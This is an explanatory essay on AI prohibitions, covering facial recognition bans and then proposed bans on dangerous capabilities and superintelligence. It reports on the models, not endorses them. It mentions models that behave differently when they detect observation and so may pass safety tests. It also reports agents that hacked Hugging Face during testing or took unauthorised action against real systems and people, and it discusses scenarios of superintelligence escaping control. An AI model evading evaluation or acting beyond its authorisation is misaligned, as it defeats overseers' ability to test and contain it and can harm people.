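### From unlocking a phone to mass surveillance

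In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that even apparently benign uses get people accustomed to facial recognition, and that American law speeds up a slide that makes mass surveillance "nearly inevitable". He concludes that only a ban will prevent it. This is a *slippery slope* argument, which objects to a harmless step because it makes a harmful one more likely. Radin's domino theory also concerns how one permitted act affects others, but the effect comes through a change in what a thing means to people.

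Hartzog's slippery slope argument depends mainly on habit. If people scan their faces at airports and concerts, they may mind less when the police do it. American law can reinforce this, because courts often ask whether someone had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". As people come to expect cameras, they can lose legal protection against them. The effect should be weaker under the AI Act, which lists the purposes for which police may scan a crowd. Public indifference does not change that list, although it would make it easier for politicians to change it.

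Buying a facial recognition system for one purpose makes it cheaper to use for others, which the legal scholar Eugene Volokh calls a cost-lowering slippery slope. Suppose a city could save €1 million a year by using facial recognition to catch shoplifters, but the cameras and software would cost €5 million a year, so it decides against the system. Later it buys the same system to find abducted children. Adding photographs of shoplifters now costs only €20,000, and a council that looks only at its budget will agree. Shoppers lose as much privacy as they would have under the original plan, but the cost no longer deters the city.

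The expense can also disappear without any such decision. In 2019 journalists at The New York Times ran a day of footage from public cameras in a Manhattan park through Amazon's facial recognition service and detected 2,750 faces for about $60. Their article, listed as Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, quotes Hartzog, who thinks faces are uniquely exposed. They are hard to hide, cameras can read them from far away, and governments already hold databases of names and faces, such as driving licence records.

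Commercial interests can push in the same direction. *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition*, by the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net, quotes a minister who wanted experiments with the technology "so that our manufacturers can make progress". A government that funds a trial for this reason has a motive to continue it whatever it shows about crime.

It is harder to show that any of these mechanisms has caused a slide. *The use of facial recognition technologies in the context of peaceful protest* (2025) describes "exponential and seemingly unrestrainable growth", including in shops that use the technology to spot known shoplifters. But growth does not prove a slippery slope, since people may have wanted each new use for its own sake. Evidence of one would have to show that an earlier use made a later one easier to introduce.

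The best evidence of this comes from the police. In 2025, just after making it possible to ban the Budapest Pride march, Hungary's parliament extended an existing police face-matching system to all petty offences, including attendance at a banned gathering. The government did not have to build anything new, which fits the cost mechanism. More than 100,000 people marched anyway, so the threat of identification does not always keep people at home. Point (h) would not have applied if the police had matched photographs afterwards instead of scanning the crowd live. In New Orleans, an existing camera network also made it easy for officers to go beyond what the law allowed.

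The evidence that convenience leads to mass surveillance is much weaker. Apple introduced face unlocking on its phones in 2017. Over the next few years, as a great many people used it every day, San Francisco and other cities banned police use of facial recognition, Facebook stopped recognising people in users' photographs, and the EU adopted its three bans. Habit may take longer to affect policy, but so far it has not stopped lawmakers from becoming stricter. The slippery slope argument is therefore much stronger for banning police camera networks than for banning face unlocking. The history of the American bans also shows that a new majority can relax a ban as easily as it can add a purpose to a list of permitted ones.

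### Banning government use but not private use

EFF reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It wants to ban all government use, including buying face data from companies, because the police have so much power over people. They can arrest someone, whereas a company that misuses the technology can lose customers or a lawsuit. EFF reports that Baltimore police used facial recognition against people protesting police violence as early as 2015.

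EFF proposes strict limits on private use. A company would need a person's written consent before collecting their faceprint, and again before disclosing it. The company could use the faceprint only to provide something the person had asked for, could never sell it, and would have to delete it once that purpose was served. It could not charge people more or make them queue longer if they refused. People could sue a company that violated their rights. Illinois has had a law like this since 2008, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under it.

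EFF opposes a complete ban on private use partly because it would make some useful work illegal. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru exposed bias in facial recognition, and the American Civil Liberties Union showed that Amazon's software wrongly matched members of Congress with arrest photographs. Both projects required using the technology. EFF therefore did not support Portland's ban on private use, although it supported the city's ban on government use. An exception for research would avoid much of this problem. But EFF also worries that a ban would stop activists from demonstrating the technology in public, and it is wary of governments keeping new technologies from the public.

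In shops, EFF's rules would have almost the same effect as a ban, because a shop cannot get written consent from everyone who walks in and so could not scan customers at the door. The real disagreement between EFF and Hartzog is about small, voluntary uses such as phones, where the evidence favours EFF. But EFF's consent rule does not solve the problem of the 100 employees, because the one who refuses is still identifiable by elimination. Limiting how companies may search their face data would protect that person better than another consent form.

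### When a fixed rule beats case-by-case review

The strongest general argument for a bright-line rule is about mistakes. It does not depend on a slippery slope, or on any claim that facial recognition is wrong in itself. A lawmaker can compare a ban with a review of each proposed use by looking at six quantities:

- *p* is the share of proposed uses that are harmful
- *H* is the harm that one of these does
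- *B* is the benefit of a harmless use
- *a* is the share of harmful uses that the reviewer wrongly approves
- *b* is the share of harmless uses that the reviewer wrongly refuses
- *c* is the cost of a review

Under review, a proposed use is harmful and gets through with probability *pa*, so the expected harm is *paH*. It is harmless and gets through with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), so the expected benefit is (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*B*. The review also costs *c*. Under a ban, there is no harm, no benefit and no review. The ban is therefore better when

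*paH* + *c* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*B*.

Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in five is harmful, a harmful use does 100 units of harm, and a harmless use brings 5 units of benefit. The reviewer wrongly approves 30% of harmful uses and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones, and each review costs 1 unit. Per proposal, the expected harm plus the cost of review is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 + 1 = 7, and the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = 3.6, so a ban is better. If the reviewer wrongly approves only 5% of harmful uses, the first figure falls to 2 and review is better. The two policies are equally good when the reviewer wrongly approves 13% of harmful uses.

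| Change to the example | Left side | Right side | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3.6 | Ban |
| Wrong approvals fall to 5% | 2 | 3.6 | Review |
| Wrong approvals stay at 30%, but a harmless use is worth 15 | 7 | 10.8 | Review |
| Wrong approvals fall to 5%, but a harmful use costs 500 | 6 | 3.6 | Ban |

Like the hospital's rule about chatbots, this kind of ban rests on a calculation that supports a fixed rule only while oversight is poor. How good oversight must be before a fixed rule is no longer justified depends on the stakes. The last row shows why the case for a ban is stronger when the possible harm is catastrophic or irreversible.

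The slippery slope fits into the same calculation. Suppose each approved use makes mass surveillance 1% more likely, and the harm from mass surveillance is 400. Each approval then adds an expected harm of 4, which reduces the value of a harmless use from 5 to 1. Even with the better reviewer, the left side is now about 2 and the right side 0.7, so the ban is again the better choice. This result depends on the 1% figure, and nobody knows whether the true figure is 1%, a tenth of that or zero.

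The formula leaves out one advantage of bright-line rules, that the public can help enforce them. If the police may never scan crowds, anyone who sees them doing it knows they are breaking the law, but if they may do it with a judge's approval, a passer-by can't tell whether they have it. The formula also treats the share of harmful proposals as fixed, although a lenient judge may encourage the police to make more of them.

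### How good the oversight is

The case for replacing point (h) with a full ban therefore depends largely on how often judges would wrongly approve a scan. The Act requires national authorities to report each year how many applications judges decided and with what result, so the public may learn how often judges refuse, but not how often they approve wrongly. As with the officers who accept VioGén's scores, a high approval rate would not prove that judges are careless. Independent experts would have to re-examine a sample of approved scans, with access to the full files, to estimate how many should have been refused.

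Oversight may be weak. A judge usually hears only from the police, since nobody can notify a suspect in advance or invite the whole crowd to object. The Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement of the Act's bans as highly scattered, with several authorities responsible for different bans within a single country. In New Orleans, live alerts continued for about two years in violation of the city's rules. That case is also a reason not to rely on a full ban, because police who ignore conditions may ignore a ban too.

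If the reason for a ban is poor oversight, a moratorium that ends once oversight has improved is better than a permanent rule. California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras ended after three years, whether or not anyone had shown that the police could use the technology responsibly. A better law would lift the ban only after independent checks had found that few harmful uses got through. Selinger and Hartzog would reject this because good oversight of each scan would not restore the obscurity that everyone loses.

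### Where the biometric bans bend

The ban on live identification has exceptions for uses with large benefits, but only for the purposes on the list. Police may scan a station for an abducted child but not for pickpockets, even if scanning would catch many of them. The ban on scraping has no such exceptions, so building a database of every face on the internet would be illegal even though it might well help to find the same child.

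The EU AI Act requires safeguards for live facial identification by police, but a judge still cannot approve a scan for a purpose outside the Act's list of permitted purposes. Untargeted scraping of facial images remains unlawful even with encryption or an audit. San Francisco's ordinance likewise bans police use of facial recognition regardless of safeguards, although anyone who defends the ban only by the error-cost argument should want to relax it once the safeguards work.

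None of the three bans mentions consent. For live identification this makes little difference, because a crowd cannot consent, and a sign at the station entrance does not give commuters a real choice. Consent matters indirectly for scraping, because a database of photographs sent in by volunteers involves no scraping. Only the ban on inferring sensitive traits overrides a real choice. It probably covers an app that guesses a user's race from a selfie, even if the user asks for the guess and nobody else sees it. A supporter of bright-line rules would accept losing that app to avoid examining every company's claim that its users had agreed.

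## Dangerous capabilities and superintelligence

An AI model that knows enough virology to help design a vaccine may also be able to help a terrorist design a virus. A *use ban* forbids the terrorist to use the model to design a virus, while a *capability ban* forbids companies to build or release any model that could help him do so, even if most of its users would be doctors. Campaigners want capability bans for the gravest dangers, above all *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The error-cost formula from the debate on facial recognition favours a ban more strongly the greater the possible harm, which here is human extinction. But the formula also requires the probability of that harm, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it for superintelligence.

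### Testing before release

A regulator can enforce a capability ban before anyone is hurt. For example, testers could ask 200 people with no training in biology to plan how to make a dangerous virus, giving half of them the model and the other half only an internet connection. If the group with the model did much better, the company would have to fix the model or keep it off the market. Under a use ban, the authorities usually act only after someone has misused the model, and by then an epidemic may have started.

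A capability ban also stops good uses. If 10,000 vaccine researchers and one terrorist would have used a model, the ban denies it to all of them. A regulator could instead allow only vetted laboratories to use the model, but that is risk management, and it would not help if someone stole the model.

Tests can also miss a capability. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarises a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, mentions models that behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. Such a model could pass a test and still be able to help a terrorist.

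Few existing rules target capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, bills and official guidance in places such as the EU, Brazil, India and Japan. It excludes military rules, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The study found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies how capable a system must be before the ban applies. Of the 39 unconditional bans, 27 name no way to detect a breach.

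Bans have the largest gaps for the most dangerous AI capabilities. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on AI that can carry out cyberattacks. They explain that bans are most common where criminal or online safety law already offered a way to write them. The EU's new ban on image generators that lack safeguards against sexual images of real people comes close to a capability ban, but a provider can comply by adding good enough filters.

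### Two public appeals

In September 2025, campaigners launched an appeal at the United Nations for an international agreement on prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The text is in the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The organisers define *red lines* as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to allow "under any circumstances". They do not endorse a specific list, but they report that the same six areas of concern came up at each of their six workshops:

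- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The organisers' examples include both bans on uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and bans on types of system, such as AI that nobody can shut down, whatever its owner wants it for. Some examples are less strict than the definition. One would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so a company could presumably authorise its own system to do so.

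The other appeal followed in October 2025 and concerns only superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing it, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has collected 71,390 signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's own polling found 64% of people agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo.

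These conditions make the prohibition a moratorium, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls it one. Unlike California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras, this one has no end date, so it will be permanent if scientists never agree that superintelligence would be safe.

### What governments have proposed

The most far-reaching bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced it in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They also want the United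 States to seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls. Fortune reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if it has not passed when a new Congress takes over in January 2027. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers in the United Kingdom also have a bill to ban superintelligence.

The American bill's definition is very broad, covering any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might well find that some models already on sale qualify. The bill also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to what its supporters fear but harder to test for.

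Most governments that want international rules are asking for risk management. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued by a group of leaders, warns of serious risks if countries fail to manage the most advanced models properly. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders asked for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, and that their supporters include 21 countries and the European Commission. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

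The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed red lines in September, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). But in late November, about five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, the UN Secretary-General was still urging countries to agree on common baselines and work towards a framework for "AI risk management", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. The only new treaty he asked for in that passage of his speech was one on autonomous weapons.

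### Choosing the least bad worst case

The usual argument for banning superintelligence is precautionary: people should not do something that might end in catastrophe, even if nobody can prove that it will. In this simple form the argument forbids far too much, since a new medicine or a new airport might conceivably end in catastrophe too. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a more careful version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He builds on John Rawls's account of when it is reasonable to follow the *maximin* rule, which is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner would use this rule only under certain conditions:

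- *Unknown probabilities*: nobody can reliably say how likely the outcomes are.
- *Unimportant gains*: people care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- *Unacceptable worst case*: the other options could lead to an outcome that nobody could accept.

He adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that far-fetched disasters do not count.

Suppose a government can either allow superintelligence now or ban it, and gives each result a score.

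| Option | If superintelligence would be safe | If it would escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 100 | −1,000 |
| Ban it | 10 | 10 |

Under maximin, the government compares −1,000 with 10 and bans superintelligence. A government that knew the probability *p* of losing control could instead calculate an average. Allowing superintelligence is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*, which is more than 10 if *p* is below about 8%. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean about 14%. The government should allow superintelligence if it uses the median and ban it if it uses the mean. The scores are also guesses, since nobody can say whether extinction is ten times or a million times as bad as success is good.

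### How well superintelligence meets the conditions

The probabilities are unknown in roughly the sense Gardiner needs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with nuclear power. A landmark American study of 1975 estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by dividing it into smaller failures, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. This works if engineers can list in advance the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system, which people use for almost anything. Jackson and colleagues find few methods for assigning probabilities to AI catastrophes, and experts disagree even about which scenarios to include. But Jackson and colleagues hope to develop better methods, and if those methods work, this reason for using maximin will disappear.

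The argument for a ban on superintelligence is weakest on the benefits people would give up. They would still have today's AI and any further progress the ban allowed, which is a lot. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, says that controllable AI tools can drive scientific discovery and cure diseases without superintelligence. If he is right, people would give up much less than it seems. But a superintelligent system might cure diseases that those tools could not, or cure them decades earlier, and a ban would then be a great loss to the people who died in the meantime.

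About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lose 60 million lives, or 0.75% of the eight billion people now alive. So, even without counting future generations, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This rough calculation is a strong argument for waiting, provided that researchers use the time to make superintelligence safer, since delay alone may achieve nothing. But the argument depends on weighing harms against benefits, so anyone who uses it needs to estimate how far the risk would fall, and can no longer rely on maximin to avoid estimating probabilities.

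Extinction is plainly an unacceptable worst case. So is a future in which people survive but have no say in what their basic goals should be, because a superintelligence beyond human control decides for them. This is the only decision that Moor would bar computers from making entirely.

There is more dispute about whether such outcomes are realistic, but recent incidents have made them harder to dismiss as science fiction. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Schwab and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases across ten test runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. These incidents show that developers can lose control of AI agents for a time. They were far less serious than extinction, but a developer who cannot contain today's agents has little reason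 to expect to contain far more capable ones.

### The dangers of a ban

Maximin supports a ban only if the ban's worst case is better than extinction. The score of 10 in the table assumes that everyone obeys the ban. If a secret military project built superintelligence anyway, without outside experts to check its work, the worst case under a ban would also be −1,000, and maximin would not favour either option.

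A ban could also make progress more sudden. While it lasted, engineers would keep making faster chips, and researchers would find ways to train models with less computing power. Whoever broke the ban, or was first to start when it ended, could then advance very quickly. According to The Future Society's summary, such efficiency gains also weaken limits on how much computing power a company may use. Enforcing a ban would also be risky, because a government that had to monitor every large computer in the country would gain powers it could abuse.

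Supporters of a ban have a reasonable answer to part of this. Training the most advanced models has so far taken large data centres of specialised chips, which inspectors could monitor without reading anyone's messages. Schwab and colleagues mention work on verifying how much computing power a developer has used without exposing the model. This answer weakens as training gets cheaper, which is a reason to use the time a ban provides rather than assume the ban can last for ever.

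The most common political objection is that a country that stops will lose its lead to one that does not. Participants at the London meeting thought that red lines on loss of control would need coordination between the United States and China, which is difficult at present. The strength of this objection depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. A country that came second might be at the mercy of a rival that could control the one it built, but if nobody could control it, everyone would lose no matter who built it first.

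No government knows which of these is true, so the objection can't simply be dismissed. It is a good argument against one country stopping alone for a long time, but a much weaker one against a treaty that takes effect only when all the leading countries have joined. The Global Call's organisers note that the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines succeeded without the largest military powers, but that example is of little use here. Each country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer, whereas a ban on superintelligence without the United States or China would not cover the companies most likely to build it.

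### A risk that others have not accepted

Another argument for a ban rests on consent. On this view, even if superintelligence is a good bet, a company may not risk other people's lives on it without their agreement. A surgeon may perform an operation that carries a 5% risk of death if the patient agrees, but doing so without asking would wrong the patient even if he recovered. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers of the Statement object that companies are pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

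People impose risks on each other all the time. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would stop all traffic. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable rule, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic roughly meets this standard. Most pedestrians also travel by car or bus or depend on goods that arrive by lorry, and the law limits drivers' speed and makes them pay for the harm they do.

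The race to superintelligence is unfair to the people it puts at risk. A few companies and their investors would make most of the profit and most of the decisions, while everyone would share the risk of extinction. Nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. Everyone would also share in cures for diseases, as a developer could point out, and that is a real advantage. But it would not make the race fair, because the people exposed have no part in deciding how much risk to run or how to divide the gains.

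Consent is also hard to obtain. If every person had to consent, a single refusal would maintain the ban, and young children and future generations could not consent at all. The Statement asks only for "strong public buy-in", which sounds like the support of a large majority. Democracies authorise most shared risks, such as nuclear power stations, in this way. But a vote in one country cannot authorise a risk to the rest of the world, and a person who voted against could fairly say that a majority has no right to gamble with her life.

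A dying patient might object that he would accept the risk for the chance of a cure, and that he never consented to the ban. The usual reply is that exposing people to death is worse than failing to save them, as Germany's Constitutional Court assumed when it ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner. If someone rejects that distinction, the consent argument is equally strong for and against a ban.

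### Why states could ban biological weapons

Jackson and colleagues cite the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines as examples of the view that some risks are intolerable and managing them is not enough. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, during the Cold War. Its members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The ban applies regardless of the military benefit or how secure the laboratory is.

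States could accept such a strict rule partly because they gave up little. A germ weapon works slowly, depends on the wind and may infect the army that uses it. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Convention also forbids biological agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine. A 1925 treaty had already outlawed the use of germ weapons in war, and most people found them repulsive.

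A ban on superintelligence would lack most of these advantages. Companies and governments expect enormous gains from the technology. A rule based on purpose would not help either, because people fear that a system built for peaceful ends would escape control. A rule like the Convention's would be much better suited to AI that helps people make biological weapons, since few legitimate users need step-by-step instructions for spreading a disease. Some participants at the London meeting wanted to apply the existing weapons treaties to AI through court rulings instead of negotiating new treaties that might be weaker. This would save time, but the treaties bind states, and a court would have to decide whether rules written for germs and bombs cover a company's chatbot.

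The Convention's great weakness is verification. It provides for no routine inspections, and a member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. By contrast, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

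The ban on biological weapons did some good despite cheating. Many countries never started a programme, and a state that has one must hide it. But the world survived the Soviet breach because the weapons mostly stayed in storage. If the fears about superintelligence are correct, a single successful breach of a ban on it could cause a catastrophe. Such a ban would therefore need far better verification than the biological weapons ban has ever had.

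### Where to draw the line

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Such a system could design a better successor, which could design a better one still. This process, called *recursive self-improvement*, is the route to superintelligence that many researchers worry about most. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were divided on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

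One problem was setting the threshold, because, as one researcher put it, the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk behind it. A legislator could ban "autonomous self-improvement", but nobody knows how to measure it, and another researcher pointed out that even ordinary programs that speed up other programs might count. A ban on any model that scores above 80% on a certain test of research skills would be easy to check. But a model that scores 85% might be harmless, and one that scores 75% might be dangerous because it is good at something the test leaves out.

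The researchers also worried that governments would set red lines too early and block useful work, or too late to achieve anything. One thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and some feared that enforcement would require authoritarian control. Another described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fits bright-line rules in general.

Several researchers preferred transparency, such as a duty to report how far a company has automated its research. This would be useful under any policy, because 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for internal use. A ban on *releasing* such a system would not affect a company that used it only to build the next one. But a reporting duty would not by itself stop a company from building a dangerous system, and a government that learned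 of one would still have to decide when to intervene.

The interviews are good evidence of the practical problems but weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. Field and colleagues did not choose whom to invite at random, and 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part. The interviews also took place a year before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds. In September 2026, several of the organisations behind the Global Call used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

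Participants in London likewise thought that any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary, because companies already use AI to improve AI and progress is continuous. But an arbitrary limit can still be useful. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour saves lives, even though nothing special happens to a car at that speed. A legislator who is unsure where the danger begins can set the limit well below the point where it might. This would also rule out useful systems that fall between the limit and the danger, so choosing a threshold partly raises the problem of forgone gains again.

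When the risk is uncertain, a legislator can also put the burden of proof on the developer. Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed this in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, under which developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. The European Commission did the opposite when it declined to ban emotion recognition at borders, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would fail. Putting the burden on developers makes more sense when the first clear evidence of failure might come too late to act on.

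### What would end each ban

The proposals differ in what would lift them, even where they cover the same systems.

| Ban | Large benefits | Safeguards | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, in the Sanders and Casar bill | No | No | No |
| Other advanced AI, in the same bill | No | Yes, once the new agency has set rules and review processes | No |
| Superintelligence, in the Statement | No | Yes, but only together with consent | Yes, but only together with safeguards |
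| Biological weapons | No | No | No |

The precautionary argument supports the Statement's moratorium better than the bill's permanent ban. The argument depends on not knowing the probabilities, which research could reveal. If scientists could show that superintelligence was almost certain to remain under control, maximin would no longer be a sensible rule, and the large gains would be a strong reason to build superintelligence. A permanent ban needs a reason that would still hold after such a discovery. The demand for consent could provide one, but only if it gives every person a veto.

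Under the Statement, even a perfectly safe superintelligence would need public support, so people could reject it because they did not want to live in a world run by machines. The Statement does not specify who would measure that support, in which countries, or how many scientists must agree to make a consensus. A law would have to specify these things, because the companies that want to build superintelligence employ many of the scientists best qualified to judge whether it is safe.
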